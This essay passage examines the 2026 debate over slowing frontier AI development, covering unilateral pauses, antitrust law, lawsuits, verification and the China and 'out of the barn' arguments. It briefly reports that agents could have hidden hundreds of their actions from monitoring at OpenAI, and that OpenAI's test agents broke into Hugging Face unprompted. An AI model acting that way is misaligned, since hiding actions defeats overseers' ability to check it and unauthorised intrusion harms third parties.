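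These steps are small, however, compared with what Amodei says is needed. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and the company's own rule provides less than a quarter of that. In September he wrote that an extra "year or two" before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk; six weeks is about a ninth of a year. The gap between what he recommends for everyone and what he does alone is a rough measure of how much restraint he thinks Anthropic can manage on its own.

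OpenAI's main proposals came from Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist. On 22 November he called for shared limits on capability that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. He thought AI might bring fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027, faster than monitoring could improve. The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* reports that he wants an industry standard to specify the first limit and the milestones for passing it, but he did not specify either or give a date.

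The limits would rest partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations, so a lower figure is better. An advantage of the measure is that it falls fairly smoothly as models get stronger, but it also depends on the test text and on how each model divides that text into pieces. Pachocki concedes that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its products became much more capable.

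Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future* hours after Amodei's second essay. They proposed limits on how far superintelligent AI may exceed people, and said these limits could loosen as safety techniques improved. They also wanted developers to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each level of capability. They wanted these standards to be shared so that a careful company would not suffer for its caution. They complained that OpenAI had to make important safety decisions without knowing what other laboratories were doing.

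The only thing OpenAI offered on its own was a record of how its models' perplexity had improved over time. It described this information as commercially sensitive, but outsiders cannot check the figures because they come from the company's private code. Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future. They did not make this conditional on what rivals do, but they also did not say how OpenAI or anyone else would know when to stop. thezvi similarly complains that Amodei promises to stop if AI proves impossible to build safely but does not explain how he would find out.

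### Possible for anyone, or only for a leader?

Three companies held something back in 2026, and all three are still in business, with no visible loss of customers or capital. This contradicts the strongest form of the claim, that a company that slows down alone will fail. Competition is now a poor excuse for not delaying a launch by a month to fix a known fault.

The pauses of 2026 do not show that a company could slow down for as long as safety might require. Apart from the delayed and shelved releases, they lasted only weeks, and most did not affect pretraining. No company has yet deliberately stayed behind for a year to see whether its customers come back, a test that would settle the question. Amodei does not claim that voluntary restraint is enough, and Tech Trenches quotes his statement that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution."

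Perhaps only a company that is ahead can hold back. Mythos fits this idea well, because Anthropic had a lead of several months and gave up much of it. So does Anthropic's written policy, which commits it to delay only while it has a significant lead. Meta is a poor fit, because Berkowitz leaves it off the list of the four biggest developers, yet Zuckerberg says it postponed Muse by several months. A company that is behind has no lead to lose, and a flawed launch might hurt it more than a late one. OpenAI's pauses don't fit well either, since it stopped in September while Anthropic was releasing a new model.

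The length of a pause therefore seems to matter more than the company's rank. If Anthropic extends its delay past January while Google keeps releasing stronger models, that will be the first real evidence that a frontier developer will accept falling behind. If Anthropic starts the run on time, the episode will have shown only that the company could tolerate a six-week delay.

### A good story for investors?

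Some critics doubt that the pauses were restraint. Tech Trenches lists the warnings that Anthropic and its leaders have made since 2019 and finds that those of 2026 repeatedly came close to a product launch or a financing event. In October, Anthropic described the pretraining delay to investors as a business risk. Eleven days after its listing, it presented the same delay in an essay as safety leadership. Nobody outside the company can confirm when pretraining was originally due to start, and Anthropic alone decides when it has done enough to begin. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is real but comes second to his commercial ambitions, because "he is not worried enough to delay going public."

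Others see the caution as a way to promote rules that would suit the company. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that rules written around developers who can afford "armies of lawyers" would let those developers shut out newcomers, Freedom Bunker reports.

The timing is suggestive, but frontier developers launch products and raise money so often that almost any announcement would fall near a launch or a funding round. The prospectus also fits this theory poorly. A company that wanted to impress investors with its caution would have emphasised it there, but thezvi found that Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. The prospectus even warned that pauses could leave the company behind its competitors. Tech Trenches, though sceptical, believes that Anthropic did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus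 carries legal risk.

The publicity the pauses received also didn't match how much the companies gave up. Anthropic probably gave up more by holding back Mythos than it will by delaying pretraining for six weeks, but the delay made headlines, while Amodei described the loss from Mythos months later in a defensive post on X. Presenting the delay this way was surely convenient for a company that had just sold shares, but that convenience does not explain why Anthropic gave up part of its lead in the spring, or why OpenAI, which had put off its own listing, shut down its best models for 11 days.

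### The race to the top

Against the charge that restraint by one company changes nothing, Amodei argues that a developer can use competition to make its rivals safer, which he calls the *race to the top*. If a safety practice helps a careful company attract better staff and more customers, other companies will copy the practice to get them back. He insists that this is different from rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

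His main example is recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of a practice they admire, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. thezvi likes the idea but thinks it could mislead, because applicants who want to seem a good fit have a reason to praise whatever Anthropic is known for. This is also one executive's recollection, and he gives no count of how often it worked.

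The spread of safety policies from Anthropic to its rivals is firmer evidence. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, argued that such a policy gives a company a commercial deadline for its safeguards, since it cannot sell a new model until they are finished. TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic* described the first serious test, in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help a novice make a biological weapon.

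But the same release showed that a company can loosen its safety policy even as rivals copy it. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define its fourth level of safeguards before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that Anthropic released Opus 4 under the third level before it had fully defined the fourth. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the old system, and that its current policy did define the capabilities that would trigger the fourth level. Rivals that had copied the policy were free to revise their own versions in the same way.

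Embedded evaluators are the best example from 2026 of a measure that began with one company's promise and spread quickly. Anthropic promised them on 12 September. Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More* reports that Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and supported access for independent evaluators. The White House Accord recommended similar steps to the whole industry before the end of the month.

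METR and the safety group Redwood Research have already used their access to find a flaw at OpenAI that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected its live safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

thezvi reports that neither company has given evaluators the full "employee-like" access it promised, because both have trade secrets to protect. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Karpf doubts that the arrangement can work without the force of law. Bank supervisors can sit among a bank's staff and still be tough, he argues, because the government put them there and can impose fines. An evaluator who works at Anthropic's pleasure for a fraction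 of its salaries will sooner or later apply for a job there.

Amodei admits that a company sets the strongest example for its rivals when it is in front, but that getting in front speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies this tradeoff. thezvi disagrees, because he considers even Anthropic's standards far too low, and he points to Amodei's concession that a company can still set an example from second place. If so, Anthropic could give up more of its lead than it has so far and still set an example.

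So far, rivals have copied the safety measures that take a developer little time. A safety policy needs staff to write it, and evaluators need workspace and system access, but neither has to delay a model. Within hours of Anthropic announcing its six-week delay, OpenAI responded by proposing limits that everyone would share.

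## Why don't the companies agree to slow down together?

If every frontier developer accepted the same limit, none would fall behind the others by keeping to it. On 12 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed Amodei's call for the industry to slow down together. Eleven weeks later, Anthropic and OpenAI were still publishing proposals for shared limits but had not announced any.

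### An agreement to produce less

An agreement between AI companies to slow down might be illegal under US antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on deals between competitors, forbids contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most such deals under the *rule of reason*, weighing a deal's benefits to competition against its harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, which means they don't consider the reasons for the deal. Deals to limit output usually fall into this group because, like price-fixing, they tend to raise prices. For example, if all the bakeries in a town agree to bake less, the price of bread goes up.

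*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that a court could see a joint pause in the same way, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding, which the society argued would lead to dangerous engineering. The court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition gives better results.

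Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had no part in any sale. But a company has to decide whether to join an agreement before any court rules. If it guesses wrong, it faces years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

The legal risk depends on how the companies organise the pause. Felstead starts from a scheme by the researchers Alaga and Schuett. Under this scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it, others stop work on similar models, and all resume once they have dealt with the danger.

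| Who decides on the pause | Antitrust risk | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Each company, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Rivals need not follow |
| An auditor with a separate contract with each company | Lower than for a direct agreement | One company's failed test still halts another's work |
| The companies, under a signed agreement | High, possibly illegal per se | Any safety defence may fail |
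| Congress, by law | Very low | Congress has to act |

Rivals will trust a pause more if it includes a firm commitment, prompt notice of failed tests, inspections and penalties for cheating. Felstead points out that these same features would help a plaintiff prove that the companies had made an agreement.

### Lawyers who see more room

Other lawyers think the companies exaggerate the problem. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, says that "legitimate collaboration in the context of safety and security" needs no exemption, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, has offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* also finds more room for joint safety work than the argument about exemptions suggests.

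These lawyers and Felstead are partly answering different questions. Companies can probably share a newly found vulnerability or a way of testing models with little legal risk. In 2014, the US antitrust agencies said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise concerns. But Mondaq notes that their statement may not settle whether rivals can legally coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases, as they would in a joint slowdown.

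The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports unattributed answers from a panel of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption, and many wanted guidance from the agencies. One thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation. Another cited the engineers' case as a reason agencies and courts may not be allowed to weigh safety against competition at all.

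The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some joint work. Courts must judge a joint research venture under the rule of reason, and if its members notify the government, a successful plaintiff recovers only actual damages. The act covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research findings, so rivals could use it to develop safety tests together. But it generally excludes agreements that restrict a member's other research, so it probably wouldn't cover a promise by OpenAI not to train its own next model. The law firm Holland & Knight says the act only partly protects pacing agreements.

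AI companies also have to satisfy European law. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler over the cleaning of diesel exhaust. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. All three had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required, but for five years they avoided competing to do so, partly by agreeing on the size of the tanks for the cleaning fluid. They had not fixed prices, but the Commission found for the first time that collusion over technical development alone amounted to a cartel.

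The carmakers agreed to protect the public less than they could, while a slowdown in AI is supposed to protect it more. But a shared safety standard can also keep companies from doing more than it requires. An agreement to test each model for at least 60 days would leave a company free to test for 90, while an agreement to test for exactly 60 would come close to what the carmakers did. The Commission did accept some of the carmakers' cooperation, such as a standard design for the opening of the fluid tank.

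### Sued for slowing down, and for carrying on

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They say that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this makes AI subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, but object to the "shortcut" of doing it by agreement.

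Their main evidence is that the other three companies' leaders publicly supported Amodei's proposals the day he published them. That may not be enough, since a 2007 Supreme Court decision requires plaintiffs in such cases to present facts that suggest an actual agreement, because rivals may act alike for their own reasons. In his essay, Amodei treated common limits as a future step and acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government support.

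The plaintiffs could also use other statements from OpenAI. Altman replied to Amodei that the company need not wait for an exemption "to begin the work", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, later said OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. He gave no details, and companies can work together on safety without agreeing to release less. Anthropic and Google also released new models that autumn, so subscribers may struggle to show that they got less for their money.

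The case is still at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in late October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*), but that ruling did not decide whether the companies had broken antitrust law.

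Four days earlier, a group of non-profits, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, had sued the same four companies and Meta for the opposite reason. They want a California court to bar the companies from developing more advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. They rely on state laws against unfair business practices and cite the executives' own warnings. If the non-profits won, all five companies would have to stop developing such models, even without an agreement between them.

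Federal guidance would only partly help. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) are revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). A company can also ask the Justice Department to review a plan and say whether the department would sue over it. But neither the guidelines nor a review stops subscribers or state attorneys general from suing.

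The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection, but only if the president wants the agreement. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and gives companies that follow the terms a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic.

### What rivals would have to see

Each company would also need proof that the others were keeping to the deal. Anthropic's conditions for a pause, which Felstead quotes, are that several well-resourced developers in several countries stop under the same terms, and that each can check the others have stopped. The companies would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

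Some limits are easier to check than others. Holland & Knight list several things the companies could limit, including the computing power used for training and the use of AI to improve AI. The companies could also set checkpoints, so that a model that could break into software at a certain rate, for example, would have to pass agreed safety tests before its developer continued.

Computing power is the easiest of these to measure, because large training runs need large buildings full of chips. Each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, so 50,000 chips draw about 70 megawatts, which is more than 50,000 American homes use. Suppliers also know how many chips they have sold or rented out, and some compete with their customers. Google and SpaceXAI, for example, both supply computing power to Anthropic.

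But an electricity meter shows only that chips are busy, not whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a way to tell the difference. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, and the developer would keep records of each training run. Inspectors would check whether the records explained the snapshots, while regulators would track where the chips went to prevent secret stockpiles. The scheme needs cooperation from chipmakers as well as developers.

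Embedded evaluators could start sooner, because they need access more than they need new technology. With full access, they could test unreleased models, read training logs, check whether staff had followed the safety rules and report incidents as they happened. They could tell rivals only whether a company was within the agreed limit, which would protect trade secrets and reduce the antitrust risk of competitors learning one another's plans.

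Evaluators cannot prove that nothing is happening out of their sight. A company might train a model on machines rented elsewhere, or its researchers might spend a pause developing a better training method to use as soon as it ends. Evaluators also rely on logs that may be incomplete, as METR and Redwood Research found at OpenAI. Checkpoints depend on good tests, but Anthropic has found that its tests gave unclear results when its models approached its danger thresholds.

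A limit on the largest training runs therefore looks more practical than a limit on progress as a whole. Pretraining can take months, which gives inspectors time to notice it, but a better algorithm can be short enough to write in a notebook, which makes it hard to detect.

### Companies that would not join

A deal between the leading companies could also fail because of companies outside it. Meta rejected a coordinated slowdown in September. If the other developers held back while Meta went ahead, they would eventually have to let it lead or abandon the deal. They could tolerate an outsider that stayed well behind, so the deal would not need every company at the start, but it would need a way to bind those that caught up.

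Smaller developers have the opposite worry. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses, argues that the leading companies' calls for stricter safety could help them keep their lead by letting them set the rules for everyone else, InfoCom reports.

A speed limit that applied only at the frontier would at first narrow the gap between the leaders and smaller companies, because the smaller companies could keep improving while the leaders waited. If the limit stayed in place for years, however, the smaller companies would catch up in capability but could then go no further, and the leaders would still have the most customers and the largest data centres. Gomez's objection is therefore much stronger against a permanent ceiling than against a temporary slowdown.

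Rules that require paperwork and testing can hurt smaller companies immediately. A $5 million safety audit would cost Anthropic about 0.03% of its revenue from the third quarter of 2026, but it could ruin a start-up. Lawmakers can avoid much of this harm by exempting small companies. California's SB 53, for example, applies its most extensive requirements only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with very large amounts of computing power.

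An exemption based on size does not solve the problem for makers of open-weight models. They cannot recall a model once they have published it, so requiring developers to be able to recall dangerous models would effectively ban open weights above a certain level of capability. Such a ban might be justified if the danger were great enough, but it would favour companies that sell access to closed models, including most of those asking for a slowdown.

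### "China will overtake us"

Trump has rejected a slowdown because he thinks it would let China get ahead, and Sacks agrees, according to InfoCom. Their argument depends on four premises:

1. A slowdown would bind American companies but not Chinese ones.
2. Chinese developers would keep up their present speed while the Americans held back.
3. The slowdown would last long enough for them to pass the Americans.
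4. Chinese leadership in AI would be worse than the dangers that the slowdown would reduce.

A private deal between American companies would not bind Chinese developers, but an agreement between governments might, and the two countries have started to talk. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Neither limits AI development. Washington and Moscow set up their Cold War hotline in 1963 but did not sign their first treaty limiting nuclear weapons systems until 1972. If AI diplomacy also took nine years to move from a communication channel to limits, the limits would come far too late for the dangers Amodei expects within a year or two.

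It is less certain that Chinese companies would keep up their speed. They need advanced chips, and the United States has restricted sales of the best ones since 2022. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was access to chips, not money. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei argues that export controls give democracies a buffer they can use to build AI more carefully. Some Chinese progress may also depend on American models. Anthropic has accused several Chinese developers of training their own models on Claude's answers. If that has helped them much, slower progress by American companies would slow them too.

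Chip controls are an imperfect answer. Smugglers get around them, Chinese companies can rent computing power abroad, and the controls give China more reason to make its own chips. The US government has also applied them inconsistently. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than earlier rules had allowed.

Whether China would overtake depends on how long the slowdown lasted and how deep it was. Suppose American companies are seven months ahead, the average gap that Epoch AI found, and Chinese companies continue at full speed:

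| American speed during the slowdown | Time until the lead is gone |
|---|---|
| Three-quarters of full speed | 28 months |
| Half of full speed | 14 months |
| Complete stop | 7 months |

This calculation is rough, because nobody can measure a lead to the month and Chinese companies may not advance at a steady pace. But it shows why the argument is stronger against a long pause than against a modest slowdown.

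The last premise depends on which danger people fear most. People who mainly fear that an authoritarian government will use AI to dominate others have a strong reason to want democracies to stay ahead. That reason is weaker for those who mainly fear humans losing control of AI, because an uncontrolled system is dangerous whichever country builds it. Amodei takes both dangers seriously, so he wants to slow down only as far as the American lead allows. Sacks considers fears of an existential threat exaggerated, so he sees an obvious drawback to a slowdown and little benefit, and better data on Chinese models would not settle his disagreement with Amodei.

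China has its own reasons to want safe AI. An AI system that escaped its developers' control would threaten the Communist Party as well as everyone else. In April 2025, Xi told the party's Politburo to develop early warning and emergency response systems for AI. Chinese regulators also require security assessments for many public chatbots, which is stricter than any US federal rule. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

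None of these measures slows China's most advanced research, and its rules for chatbots are partly about political content. A country that is behind may see a freeze much as Gomez does, as a way for those in the lead to stay there. China's record makes cooperation on accidents and dangerous misuse plausible, but there is much less evidence that it would accept a limit on capability while the United States was ahead.

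### A president who opposes a slowdown

A government could remove several of these obstacles at once. Felstead writes that if Congress required all developers to stop at certain danger levels, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because the companies would be obeying a law rather than conspiring. Regulators could also inspect companies that did not want to take part.

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers called on the US government to support a global effort to slow down automated AI development. In their public letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, they acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Huamani. The letter is useful evidence because they see that pressure from inside the companies. But they have an interest in presenting the problem as one their employers cannot solve alone.

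The subscribers who sued in September cite the letter as an early sign of a conspiracy. That part of their case looks weak, because American courts have long protected the right of competitors to lobby the government together, even for laws that would reduce competition. But the companies may not jointly hold back products to pressure the government. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against trial lawyers in Washington who had together refused to take court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees. By the same reasoning, AI companies can jointly ask Congress for a pause, but they would take a legal risk if they started one together while they waited.

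Trump offered the companies a voluntary agreement instead. On 29 September, he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The companies face no legal penalty if they ignore it, and it doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. The lack of a speed limit may be why Meta and Nvidia could sign it even though their leaders have faith in market pressure.

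The Accord could still make a later slowdown easier if its auditors gained enough access to check what the companies were doing. But the president's support would not make an agreement to slow down legal. In a 1940 case, oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved their scheme to prop up petrol prices. The Supreme Court said that such approval gave them no immunity without authority from Congress.

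Members of Congress have proposed stronger rules. According to InfoCom, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would make developers submit new models to independent evaluators. Senate Majority Leader John Thune is working with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar on another bill, which would let the commerce secretary order safety tests before a model's release. OpenAI reportedly supports both. Mandatory tests could delay a dangerous model, but neither bill, as InfoCom describes it, would set a common pace for AI companies.

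The politics may be changing. Head Topics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX* reports that Democrats won back control of Congress in the November midterm elections, and that Trump has expressed openness to more guardrails. A Democratic majority makes a law that slows development easier to pass, but Trump could still veto it.

### Safety or a moat?

Critics have good reasons to suspect the companies' motives. A company that has spent billions on a model wants to sell it for as long as possible before a better one replaces it. If all the leading companies released new models less often, each could spend less on training and earn more from every model. They could cite safety as the reason for the delay, and if they wrote the safety rules, they could make them too expensive for newcomers to follow. When an industry bends the rules meant to control it to its own advantage,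 this is called *regulatory capture*.

The companies have also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the FTC, answered that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". An expert on the Chamber of Commerce's panel added that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The European carmakers show that companies can run a cartel through technical meetings without discussing prices.

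So far, though, the AI companies have not behaved much like a cartel. They kept releasing models through the autumn, and they disagree about what they want from the government. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, while Altman and Lehane said OpenAI could begin without one. Some of them are also on opposite sides politically. Greg Brockman of OpenAI has helped fund Leading the Future, which campaigns against strict state AI laws. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour stronger rules.

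Some of what the companies propose would also limit their own power. Amodei wants regulators to be able to block Anthropic's models, whereas cartels do not normally ask outsiders to block their members' sales. The non-profits that sued in November, which have nothing to gain from higher AI profits, go further than the companies and want the leading companies to stop developing advanced models altogether.

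The companies can still benefit from rules that make the public safer, as Bueno de Mesquita's work on AI races suggests. Their self-interest is a good reason to examine the terms of such rules closely, and some of their record is grounds for suspicion. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 before it called for national rules, and several developers weakened their own promises to pause while asking for limits on everyone.

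The charge of regulatory capture is most convincing against a broad antitrust exemption that would let the companies decide among themselves how fast to go. Felstead wants the companies to be able to cooperate, but also opposes such an exemption. The charge is much weaker against a law that had a regulator set the limit, exempted smaller companies and let the restrictions expire unless Congress renewed them.

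## What does the "out of the barn" argument claim?

A law can bind every developer in the country that passes it, but it cannot call back a model that people have already downloaded. Some people conclude that AI rules have come too late. Written out in full, their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People whom no rule can reach already have the capability.
2. Nobody can take it away from them.
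3. Binding the companies that rules can still reach would prevent little harm.
4. Regulation is therefore too late.

People rarely set out all four steps. Most state only the first or second, by saying that the horse has left the barn, the cat is out of the bag or the genie is out of the bottle, and leave the listener to supply the third. But the conclusion depends most on the third step, and that step can be wrong. For example, some people will always drive without a licence, but licensing everyone else still prevents crashes.

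### What has escaped?

People who make the argument disagree about what has got out. Some say it is the model weights. *AI Regulation*, a 2024 paper from Capstone, a firm that advises investors on policy, said the AI cat was "already out of the proverbial bag" and pointed to open models from Meta and Mistral. It described the technology as "essentially available to anyone with some time on their hands" and the money to rent chips.

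The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the argument to AI methods in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, writing that "the AI cat is obviously already out of the bag" because anyone can learn to build AI from free courses, books and papers. But people who learn this way still lack the chips to train a frontier model, and developers now keep many of their best methods secret. Published methods matter more for small models. Capstone cites a Google technique for training specialised models 1/500th the size of the large model they learn from.

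A third version of the argument is about other countries. In February, the California congressman Liccardo (2026) wrote in *Congress Shouldn’t Stop AI Innovation* that "no amount of regulation will stop AI development" and warned that slower innovation would let China write the rules.

Others think regulation comes too late because people already depend too heavily on AI products. The consultant Dennis McDonald pointed to the huge numbers of people and institutions using ChatGPT and GPT-4, and wrote that in some cases "the horse is already out of the barn." This argument is about the disruption that restrictions would cause more than whether they can be enforced, since a regulator can easily find a company that sells AI to banks or hospitals. A product can still be withdrawn after people come to depend on it. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its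 Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, and Anthropic took both offline for everyone, according to Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*. This disrupted the work of a start-up founder who had come to rely on Fable and said it was "almost like a drug".

### Regret and opposition

Many people who say the horse is out of the barn still want AI regulated. Kevin Townsend's 2024 analysis for SecurityWeek, *Can AI be Meaningfully Regulated, or is Regulation a Deceitful Fudge?*, says that "this horse has already bolted" and that of course governments must regulate AI. A columnist in The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) wanted governments to try even though "in all probability, the attempt will fail". The Winnipeg Free Press' October 2026 editorial, *Time for AI guardrails is right now*, saw little chance of reversing AI's spread but still called for immediate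 guardrails. These writers think the spread of AI makes regulation harder and more urgent.

In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, August (2026) thinks slowing the race may be impossible, but that oversight could work without the industry's permission. She separates these two aims, which the "out of the barn" metaphor combines.

Andreessen, by contrast, used the argument to oppose restrictions. He thought that stopping the spread of AI would take totalitarian control over computers. Liccardo was arguing more narrowly against Senator Bernie Sanders' call for a moratorium on building data centres, and three months later he published *AI doesn’t need a regulator. It needs a referee*. His remark that no regulation will stop AI is therefore a poor guide to what he thinks of regulation in general.

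The largest industry campaign of 2026 was a letter published in July by 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Andreessen's firm. Microsoft later counted more than 270 signatories. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) comes close to the barn argument when it concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control", but it calls restrictions on open models "premature" rather than too late. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to head off a US ban or limit.

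Both sides of that dispute have money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies can run their own models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted that Anthropic, which sells only closed models, did not sign. Anthropic would gain if open rivals faced limits. Google and OpenAI did sign, though they too sell mostly closed models. Amodei wrote in Anthropic's reply that the company had never sought a ban on open weights, and that harmless open models were a public good.

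### From this model to the next

The "out of the barn" argument uses models that already exist to draw a conclusion about all models, including ones nobody has built. In the summer of 2026, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched the best of the previous generation of American models, according to Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI*. The newest generation included Mythos, whose weights Anthropic still held. Anyone could download GLM-5.2, which showed that rules came too late for its level of capability, but not that they came too late for the next.

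A defender of the argument can answer that the next level will spread too. Mint expected Chinese developers to need longer to catch up with Mythos, but thought that this "buys months, or a year at most." If so, a rule on new models can only delay their spread. The delay is still useful if people use it well, for instance by finding software flaws with the new model and fixing them before criminals have a similar one.

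### From "cannot stop everyone" to "cannot help"

A rule can do a lot of good even though no rule will stop everybody. Suppose a share r of AI-assisted crime uses models from companies the law can reach, and a rule blocks all of that use. A share s of the blocked criminals then switch to a model the law cannot reach and do as much damage as before. AI-assisted crime falls by r(1 − s). If r is 60% and half of the blocked criminals switch, it falls by 30%. The rule would be useless only if r were close to zero or s close to one.

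Both shares depend on who the criminals are. The law firm Mishcon de Reya warns that limits on open models will not keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated actors. A state hacking unit can run its own copy of a model, so s is close to one for that unit. A teenager who asks a chatbot for help with a scam is much more likely to give up.

The reply is weaker for catastrophes, because one sophisticated group could be enough to cause one. But the number of groups still matters. If each group with a dangerous capability had a one in 10,000 chance per year of using it to cause a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a year would be 63% with 10,000 groups and 1% with 100. The real benefit of having fewer groups would be smaller, since those that remained would probably be the most skilled and determined, but a rule that didn't stop every group could still prevent most of the danger.

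### From building AI to using it

Liccardo may well be right that regulation will not stop AI development, but most regulation doesn't try to. A bank that uses AI to decide who gets a loan must still obey the law against discrimination, wherever the model came from.

Townsend writes that the European Union's AI Act concentrates on how people use AI because the models already exist. His explanation is incomplete, since the final act also puts duties on companies that develop general-purpose models. But it shows how someone can believe that rules on building AI came too late and still support rules on using it.

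Rules on how AI is used cannot cover everything either. OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face without any customer asking them to, so only rules that apply before a sale could have prevented that attack.

### A published model and its successor

OpenAI published the weights of its model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The model runs on a single high-end chip, and anyone may copy and modify it. Suppose OpenAI is now training a much stronger successor and has not decided whether to publish its weights too.

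| Measure | The model published in 2025 | The successor in training |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests before release | Too late | Can delay or prevent release |
| Limits on computing power for training | Little effect | Can slow or stop training |
| A duty to guard the weights against theft | Pointless | Keeps copies from getting out |
| An order to withdraw the model | Clears public websites but misses private copies | Works unless someone has published or stolen the weights |
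| Checks by cloud companies on their customers | Can catch users who rent machines | Same |
| Laws against hacking and fraud | Apply to any user the police can find | Same |
| Repairing software and screening orders for DNA | Protects against misuse of any model | Same |

The first three measures come too late for the 2025 model, as the "out of the barn" argument claims, but not for its successor. The last three can still reduce the harm from both models.

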